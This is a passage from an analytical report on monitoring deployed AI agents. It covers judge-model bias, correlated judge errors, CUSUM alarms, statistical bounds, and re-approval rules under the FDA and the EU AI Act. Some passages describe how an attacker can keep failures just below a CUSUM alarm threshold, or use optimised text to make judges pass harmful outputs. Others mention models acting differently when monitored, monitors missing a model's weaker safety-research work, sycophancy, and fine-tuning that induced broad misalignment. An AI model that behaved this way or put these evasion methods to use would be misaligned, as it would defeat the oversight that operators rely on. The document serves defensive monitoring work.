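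The bias may arise partly because a model that misreads a problem while writing a program misreads it the same way while grading. It occurred despite high overall accuracy and a completely objective standard.

Newer models also favour their own answers. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but was less strict with itself. The extra credit it gave its own answers was about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. If a company uses the same model to write and check its reports, the checks will therefore probably miss more errors than the model's published accuracy as a judge suggests.

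### Why a second opinion adds less than it seems

Using a judge from a different developer helps, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

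A judge model misses mistakes that it shares with the agent it grades. If both misread a date format, for example, the judge will approve the agent's report. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones. They recommend measuring a judge's error rate separately for each model it grades.

The same problem limits a panel of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel contains roughly as much independent information as

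n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. For the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on general pairs, ρ was 0.56, so n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average judge alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the models' individual error rates of 28 to 36 percent are probably higher than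 they would be for checking invoices. The finding that unanimous models are less reliable than unanimous independent judges should carry over to other tasks better than the exact figures.

Adding judges helps if they differ enough from the rest of the panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, n_eff on the safety pairs rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority's accuracy from 67 to 71 percent. That improvement is too small to let a company stop reviewing outputs by hand.

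### Correcting a judge with human labels

If a company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total even though it cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a share p of outputs is bad. The judge flags a share t of the bad outputs and, by mistake, a share f of the good ones. The share it flags overall is

q = f + (t − f) · p

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small sample to estimate t and f, and the judge labels a much larger one. Rearranging the relation gives p = (q − f) / (t − f). If the judge catches 80 percent of bad outputs, wrongly flags 4 percent of good ones, and flags 6 percent overall, then the true failure rate is 0.02 / 0.76, or about 2.6 percent, less than half the raw 6 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the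 same kind of correction, with a margin of error.

That margin can be wide. If the false alarm rate were 5 percent instead of 4, the estimate would fall by half, to 1.3 percent. A sample of 100 good outputs labeled by humans is too small to distinguish those two rates reliably. Feng and colleagues therefore make their test stricter when there are few human labels. They also show that a poor judge can make the result less informative than the human labels alone.

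Measuring t is even harder when failures are rare, because someone has to find enough of them first. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, finding 100 bad ones by random search would take about a million reviews. A company can write fake bad outputs instead, but this measures how well the judge catches fakes rather than real failures.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people's labels contain errors, t and f measure how often the judge agrees with the reviewer, not how often the judge is right. If the judge and the reviewer both overlook the same kind of forged invoice, the correction won't account for the invoices they missed.

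### Detecting a rise in failures

After grading outputs, the company needs a rule for telling a real rise in failures from bad luck. An alarm after every failure would be far too sensitive. A monthly average would be slow, because good results from early in the month would hide a problem that began later.

The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, is the standard compromise. E. S. Page published it in 1954. The company chooses a normal failure rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that it wants to detect. Each graded output then gets a score ℓ, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the worse rate than at the normal one:

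- ln(p₁ / p₀) for a failure
- ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) for a pass

The rule keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold b:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0 and an alarm when Wₙ ≥ b

The reset stops a long good record from building up credit that would delay the alarm later.

Suppose the normal failure rate is 1 percent and the company wants to detect a rise to 3 percent. Each failure adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the total, and each pass subtracts about 0.02, so it takes about 54 passes to cancel one failure. The total drifts down and stays near zero while the rate is 1 percent, then drifts up if the rate rises to 3 percent.

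The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will tolerate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that a threshold of ln A guarantees an average of at least A outputs between false alarms. For A = 10,000, the threshold is about 9.2. Nine failures in quick succession would reach it.

The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the amount that each output adds after the change. This amount is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

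D = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) = 0.0132

So the rule detects the change after about 700 outputs (9.2 / 0.0132). By then the agent has made about 21 mistakes, compared with the 7 it would have made at the old rate. When false alarms are rare, no other rule with the same false alarm rate can have a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

Small changes take much longer to detect. The table keeps the threshold at 9.2 and sets the rule for each change in turn.

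| Change in failure rate | Average outputs before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 percent to 10 percent | About 64 |
| 1 percent to 3 percent | About 700 |
| 1 percent to 1.5 percent | About 8,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 | About 71,000 |

These figures are counts of graded outputs. If an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day and people grade 100 of them, grading 700 takes a week. In that week the agent makes about 2,100 mistakes across its 70,000 outputs, instead of 700.

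An imperfect judge that grades every output can detect a change faster. The judge in the earlier example catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 4 percent of good outputs. If the real failure rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, the share of outputs it flags rises from 4.8 to 6.3 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 4,000 outputs, which this agent produces in less than half a day. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the agent's new mistakes are ones that the judge also makes, the share flagged may not rise at all.

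*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) also applies the rule within a single answer, treating the start of a fabricated passage as the change. In the passages it caught, a trained version of the rule raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, while a simpler method needed 31. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens.

### What a run of clean outputs proves

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent outputs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

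p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean outputs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 1 percent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean outputs, and checking those by hand at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day makes about 90,000 in three months. If people checked a random 5 percent and found nothing wrong, the record covers only 4,500 payments. The upper bound on the rate of bad payments is then about 1 in 1,500, so as many as 60 of the 90,000 could have been bad without contradicting the record. That is the worst case, and the true number may well be zero.

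The formula also assumes that every check is correct. If the checker catches only 70 percent of failures, a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 43,000 outputs without a flag instead of 30,000.

Earlier checks are weaker evidence about a new version of the model, because they tested a different system. If the provider changes the model every month, the 4,500 checks become three sets of 1,500, and each set supports a bound of only 1 in 500 for its own version. Combining the sets would require separate evidence that the versions behave alike.

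### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

A monitor can look excellent in testing and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it catches 95 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and 1 output in 10,000 is harmful. A million outputs then divide as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

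Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94 percent) are correct, even though the monitor isn't faulty. Harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct alerts.

The number of alerts is also nearly useless for tracking the harm. If the rate of harmful outputs tripled, alerts would rise only from 10,094 to 10,282 per million, an increase that normal weekly variation could easily hide.

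Such a monitor can still be useful. Reading its alerts at two minutes each takes about 340 hours and finds 95 of the 100 harmful outputs, whereas reading all one million outputs would take more than 33,000 hours. Whether the false alerts are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. Holding a payment for a few hours is a minor nuisance, but shutting down the agent 10,000 times would make it unusable.

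A second monitor could check everything the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. If it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, more than 5,000 false alerts would remain, and fewer than 2 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct. Testing the two monitors separately would not reveal these shared errors.

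### When outputs are not independent

The 3/n bound and the basic CUSUM calculation treat outputs as independent trials, like repeated tosses of one coin. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed models rarely satisfy this assumption. People change their questions after reading earlier replies, the documents that a model retrieves change, and the results of one tool call influence the next.

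The simplest problem is that many trials are near-repeats. Suppose an agent has processed 30,000 invoices without a mistake, 300 from each of 100 suppliers. Each supplier uses one template, so an agent that reads the first invoice correctly will probably read the rest correctly. If the correlation between results for the same supplier is 0.1, the formula used for panels of judges shows that the record is equivalent to 30,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), or about 970 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 320.

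A shift in the inputs is worse, because more data of the old kind doesn't help. If the company starts buying from suppliers whose invoices are in another language, the clean record covers hardly any documents like the new ones. The same problem affects judges, because their error rates were also measured on the old inputs.

A clean record is least relevant when someone attacks the model. The record comes from the usual mix of business inputs, but an attacker looks for an input on which the model nearly always fails and sends only that. A model that fails on one in a million ordinary invoices can fail every time on a carefully written one, and 30,000 clean outputs would not have shown this.

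Attackers can also target the check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent, and other work in which optimised text made judges pass every harmful output. Someone who knows the CUSUM settings can keep the failure rate low enough to avoid a prompt alarm. In the example with rates of 1 and 3 percent, the running total tends to rise only if the failure rate exceeds about 1.8 percent. An attacker who raised the rate from the usual 1 percent to 1.7 percent would rarely cause a prompt alarm, and could commit 70 thefts a day through an agent that produces 10,000 outputs a day.

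Xie sees these difficulties as a reason to monitor continuously rather than give up on statistics. Versions of the CUSUM rule for dependent data compare each result with what the earlier results would predict. Someone still has to model the dependence, which is feasible when it comes from suppliers' templates but much harder when it comes from an intelligent opponent. Xie adds that when an alarm sounds, the company may have to suspend its accuracy estimates and rebuild them, because they described the system before it changed.

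### What practitioners told NIST

Each of these calculations needs something a company may not have, such as a normal failure rate or a set of trustworthy labels. NIST has documented how common this problem is. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4).

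They sort monitoring into six categories:

- *Functionality*: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- *Operational*: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- *Human factors*: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality.
- *Security*: whether the system is secure against attack and misuse.
- *Compliance*: whether it follows the relevant laws, standards and rules.
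- *Large-scale impacts*: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Most output testing falls under functionality, where participants described trouble with drift. One wanted to know how to detect when a model becomes stale. Others said that performance baselines were missing and that there was no agreement on how large a deviation should trigger a review. Without these, a company has to guess the values of p₀ and p₁.

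Rao and colleagues cite research which found that true labels, the correct answers for a model's outputs, are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment. A company may learn that an invoice was forged only when the real supplier complains a month later. A CUSUM rule that depends on those complaints will be a month behind, even if its threshold is well set.

Customers and outside monitors often cannot see a model's data, components or reasoning, so changes can stay hidden from them. For security, the main barrier is deceptive behaviour, where a system acts differently when it detects monitoring. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, methods for detecting such behaviour are underexplored.

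Participants also disagreed about, or did not know, how often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and judge models. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another complained that the field ignores the uncertainty in its monitoring results.

NIST AI 800-4 collects opinions and published findings but does not test or recommend any monitoring method. Its workshops took place before many of the 2026 measurements of judge errors. The report is good evidence that experienced people lacked agreed methods in 2025, but it cannot show how well a careful company could do with existing methods.

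### Is an imperfect check better than one at launch?

An obvious reply to these limits is that a company that tests its model only once, at launch, has even less to go on. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence for this in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*. They compared companies that host the same open models and found large differences in quality. On one set of mathematics questions, accuracy for the same Llama model ranged from 40 to 75 percent depending on the host. They repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by day 13, and in 2 of 18 between day 13 and day 43.

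He and colleagues then used their data to simulate a program that sends each request to a cheap but acceptable host. When the program retested the hosts on a schedule, a host that got worse just after a test kept receiving requests until the next test.

| Method | Answers from hosts below the quality limit |
|---|---|
| Retest every 1,600 rounds | 38.6 percent |
| Retest every 400 rounds | 14.3 percent |
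| Retest every 100 rounds | 3.7 percent |
| Continuous checks on answers in use | 0.2 to 0.7 percent |

Continuous checking also needed far fewer special test requests, which cost $17 to $28 in the simulation, compared with $1,740 for retesting every 100 rounds. The comparison slightly favors continuous checking, because that system also refused to use any host not yet shown to be reliable. But when the researchers added the same continuous checks to the scheduled system, its share of bad answers after a host got worse fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent. Most of the protection against later decline therefore came from checking answers during use.

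In those runs the program received accurate grades. He and colleagues also tried inaccurate ones, and the kind of error mattered more than the amount. When a random 20 percent of the grades were wrong, the program sent 95 to 97 percent of requests to its trusted, expensive host, which kept customers safe but saved them little money. When the judge consistently overrated one weak host, the program trusted that host, and the share of bad answers rose sharply as the bias grew. Test questions with known answers prevented the program from admitting a bad host, and a small audit with correct labels greatly reduced the harm from a host whose answers got worse later.

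The reply is therefore right that repeated checks can detect changes. A check with random errors still reveals large changes if it covers enough outputs, while a single test at launch cannot reveal later ones. The reply is weaker for errors that the judge shares with the agent and for failures that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research.

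An imperfect check can leave a company worse off if the company relaxes a limit because of it. Suppose the owner of the payments agent raises the agent's daily cap from $5,000 to $50,000 because a judge model has found no problems. If the judge has the same blind spot as the agent, a fraudster who finds it can take ten times as much each day.

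## When a changed model must be checked again

A company that tests an agent before giving it a permission must decide after each later change whether the results still apply. Repeating every test each time someone edited a prompt would keep the agent out of service for much of the month, so the company needs a way to identify the changes that require retesting.

A *material change* is one large enough that the earlier evidence no longer supports the permission granted. Whether a change is material therefore depends on the permission too. Suppose a company accepts a bad-payment rate of at most L, its tests of the old version support an upper bound of u, and the change could add at most d. The change is material if

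u + d > L

If u is 0.5 percent and d is 0.3 percent, the new bound is 0.8 percent. An agent with a limit of 1 percent can keep its permission, but one that pays larger sums and has a limit of 0.6 percent can't.

Nobody knows d before testing the new version, so a company has to guess from indirect signs, such as which component changed, or run a short test to find out whether it needs a long one.

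Some permissions remain justified however the model changes. If the company lets its agent pay new accounts only because a gateway caps those payments at $5,000 a day, that reason still holds when the model gets worse, because the cap does not depend on the model.

### A prompt, a compressed copy and a new tool

Rewording a system prompt can change an agent a great deal without altering its weights. OpenAI's first repair of the sycophantic GPT-4o was a new prompt, and an instruction to be careful widened GPT-6 Astra's gap on safety research by half. The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether earlier tests still hold. An expense agent's fraud tests almost certainly still hold if the company rewrites its greeting, but they no longer hold if the company deletes the sentence telling the agent to query claims without receipts. For edits in between, a short test is easy because the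 company controls the prompt and can restore the old one.

Compressing a model's weights changes almost every stored number, so any hash comparison fails, yet the compressed copy may answer most questions just as well. For an assistant that summarises the canteen menu, the change is probably not material. For an agent that uses tools, it is material until someone has tested the copy on tool calls, where some hosts of Kimi K2 differed noticeably from the reference.

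Adding a tool can leave the weights and the prompt unchanged, but the agent did not have that tool in any of the old tests. If the expense agent gains a tool that edits suppliers' bank details, it could add a fraudster's account to the list of accounts the company already pays, and the $5,000 cap would no longer apply. A read-only tool is less dangerous, but it may expose the agent to text written by strangers.

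The European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, is useful in such cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that under this guidance makers should ask whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or makes a known risk more likely or more damaging. The bank-details tool does all three. But a hash of the weights would flag only the compressed copy, which may be the least harmful of these changes.

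### Fixing the version

The simplest policy is to prevent change. A company can request a dated snapshot or, with an open model, keep its own copy of the weights. Its evidence about the weights then stays valid, although something can still go wrong on a provider's servers.

A company that stays on one snapshot gets repairs late. If the provider finds that the snapshot is easy to jailbreak and fixes this in the next one, the company is still running a model with a known weakness. Under zero trust, a laptop with a known weakness should get less access, and it is hard to see why a model should be treated more leniently.

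A fixed version also stops being available when the provider retires it. Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to its successor. A company that had spent the first three weeks testing the model would have had five weeks to use it. An open model never expires in this way, but a company using one has to make or find its own fixes.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version first serves a small share of the traffic and takes over the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If a new version of the earlier agent, which produces 10,000 outputs a day, raises the failure rate from 1 to 3 percent, reviewers need about a week, or 700 graded outputs, to notice. During that week, the new version causes about 1,400 extra mistakes if it handles all the traffic, but only about 14 if it handles just the 100 outputs a day that people grade.

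These numbers make a small first release appealing, but the 14 mistakes affect real customers, who may not know they are in the first group. CERRE describes providers randomly routing selected users to an updated model to compare it with the current one, sometimes after asking them to opt in. The first users may also misjudge the model, as OpenAI found when its small trial group seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. A failure that affects one output in 10,000 will probably not appear among 700, and an attacker who has found a weakness can wait for the full release.

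During the trial, two models run under the same name, so a customer who tests the service that week can't be sure which one produced the results.

### Permissions that lapse

The policy closest to zero trust is to withdraw a permission automatically when the thing that earned it changes. It could work like this:

1. The company records the approved model version, a hash of the prompt, and the version of each tool.
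2. The policy engine compares the agent's current setup with this record before each session.
3. If anything differs, the agent drops to a lower level of authority, such as drafting payments for a person to approve.
4. The company repeats the relevant tests. If the agent passes, the new setup becomes the approved one and the permission returns.

Re-testing an agent after every change checks whether it can still be trusted, but interrupts its work. If an agent's components change 12 times a month and each re-test takes six hours, the agent spends 72 hours a month, or 10 percent of its time, at reduced authority. If the company re-tests only the three changes it considers material, the figure falls to 18 hours, but the company won't notice if it misjudged any of the other nine.

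The interruptions may also lead staff to put off security fixes, because they know an update will stop the agent for an afternoon. If the record includes shared documents, anyone who can edit one can take the agent out of service. Falling back to the previous approved version would reduce both problems, provided that version is still available and safe to use.

A rule that ends a permission when a change is recorded will miss unrecorded changes, such as a provider's new safety filter, so the permission needs an expiry date too. The permission could also lapse when the cheap daily tests detect a change in the model's output, even though those tests can't identify what changed.

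For an agent that moves money, it is probably best to combine two approaches. A rule that approval lapses after any change suits the agent's prompts and tools, because the company can see every change to them. For the model, the company can fix the version, test the successor before the old version is retired, and then introduce the successor in stages.

### Changes approved in advance: the FDA

Regulators of physical products faced this problem before companies used AI agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device can require another review. This approach suits products that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

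The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and asks the agency to approve them together with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

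For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that marks possible tumours on lung scans might state in its plan that it will retrain the program on images from two more brands of scanner. The method would specify where the images come from, which scans the maker will hold back for testing, and the result a new version must reach, such as finding 92 percent of tumours with no decline in any age group. In the impact assessment, the maker might acknowledge that retraining could cause more false alarms on older scanners and explain how the tests would reveal this.

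The maker can release the retrained program without another submission if it finds 93 percent and meets the other conditions, but can't use the plan to release it if it finds only 90 percent. Teaching the program to detect broken ribs would fall outside the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, says the guidance also covers labelling and the maker's quality system.

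The FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind in 2020, well before the present guidance. The software guides users through taking ultrasound pictures of the heart.

Approval in advance moves trust from a particular model to a procedure. This is better than freezing the device, because patients get improvements sooner and the agency still sets the conditions. It works best where the task is narrow, the maker controls every update, and someone can establish the correct answer, for example by doing a biopsy of a suspected tumour.

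The procedure can catch a problem only if the maker thought to include a test that detects it. A change control plan built on the evaluations that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy would have let that update through with a regulator's approval. The plans should work better for medical software, mainly because it has fewer ways than a chatbot to behave in ways its maker didn't expect.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

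The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must first carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

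A substantial modification calls for a new assessment. CERRE describes this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* explicitly excludes changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider settled those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

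The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers a change of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. These examples fit conventional software. CERRE's paper, by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, shows how much harder the judgement is for AI. A retailer buys a system that an assessment has approved for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If its staff start using the system to choose employees for promotion, and add performance reviews and video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are less clear:

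- Staff retrain the system on the latest year of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- They lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page, which changes neither the code nor the training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the system's predictions changes significantly.

A change that would otherwise require a new check may not need one if the first assessment anticipated it. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A broad description is fair if the provider has tested the whole range of changes it covers. Without those tests, it exempts changes that nobody has examined from a new check.

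Small updates can also add up. In the earlier formula, suppose the limit is 1 percent, the tested bound is 0.5 percent, and each update could add 0.1 percentage points. No single update is material compared with the version before it, but the sixth raises the bound to 1.1 percent. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and the series that includes its paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The periodic check is still a sensible safeguard, and a company can achieve much the same by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested.

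A change to one AI system can also cause harm through another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system under a declared plan, and its ratings for elderly patients improve. The second system now receives ratings on a different scale from those it was tested with, and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Nobody has modified the second system, and the modification to the first was probably not substantial.

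### Who decides, and from when

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It therefore also judges first whether its own update is substantial, although the authorities can challenge that judgement later. Where the procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, that body decides. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, explains that the body can require a new assessment or approve the change by supplementing the existing certificate.

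An outside decision is more credible but slow. AESIA estimates that assessing a medical device in Spain takes roughly 6 to 12 months on average, and recent cases have taken as long as 18. A re-assessment should be quicker, because EU product guidance lets a maker skip tests on anything the change did not affect. Still, Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for eight weeks before Google redirected its users, so an assessment that took 6 to 12 months would have approved a model that was no longer available.

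None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the listed uses, such as hiring |
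| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing all their old products at once, but it gives providers a reason not to improve them. A hiring tool from 2027 could stay outside the rules for years if its vendor makes no significant design changes.

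The Act also requires each provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation, and report serious incidents. The July amendments replaced the plan's compulsory template with guidance that includes a voluntary one, so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own systems. The guidance is due only three months before the first high-risk rules start. Monitoring matters most for unannounced changes, because a provider that measures results can notice a decline without knowing its cause. How well it works will depend on what providers choose to measure.

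### When the customer cannot see the change

Both legal approaches rely on whoever is responsible for a product knowing when it changes. They often don't know if the product is built on someone else's general-purpose model. Suppose a company uses a chatbot provider's API to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general system a high-risk purpose, so it must carry out the assessment. If the chatbot provider later replaces the model, the assessment may no longer hold, and the company may not know about the change.

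The chatbot itself usually has no earlier assessment to compare it with. CERRE points out that the rule on substantial modification depends on such a baseline, so it does not fit general-purpose systems well. The rule is even harder to apply to agents, because one that an office uses for general errands might begin comparing job candidates as a step in a larger task, even though no one decided to use it for hiring.

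The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have a separate test for when someone who modifies a model takes on its maker's duties. The main criterion is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed substantially, and a threshold for the computing power spent on the modification serves only as an indication. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that some modifications substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much computation. In the experiments on insecure code, 43 adjustments to the weights were enough to make some models broadly misaligned, and a new system prompt needs no training.

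An FDA-style plan has the same difficulty, because a device maker cannot list in advance the changes that a separate AI company will make. The device maker could promise to adopt each new model only after the model passes set tests, but this works only if the old model stays available until the tests are finished. Both systems can therefore work for a general-purpose model, but they give the customer little protection unless the customer can stay on a chosen version and learns of its replacement in time.

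The law on notice is thin. CERRE calls the AI Act "largely silent" on how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. These duties come closest:

- A provider whose system a notified body has certified must tell that body about relevant changes it intends to make, and about any others it becomes aware of.
- A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.
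- Makers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on them.

None of these clearly requires a model's maker to warn customers before replacing the model. The written agreement could require a warning, but a small company has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. A system's original provider can also avoid one duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a provider would still have the duties of a component supplier. A company that modifies someone else's system also does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider.

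CERRE asks the EU's AI Office to clarify who must notify whom, but does not propose specific terms. A useful notice would give the date of the change, the layer it affects and the provider's test results from before and after, and would guarantee a period in which customers can use both versions. Large providers already publish some of this voluntarily. The guaranteed overlap is probably the most valuable part, because a company that learns of a change on the day it happens must either stop its agent or run an untested one.

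A provider can notify customers only of changes it knows about. Anthropic, for example, could not have warned its customers in advance about the server faults of August 2025.
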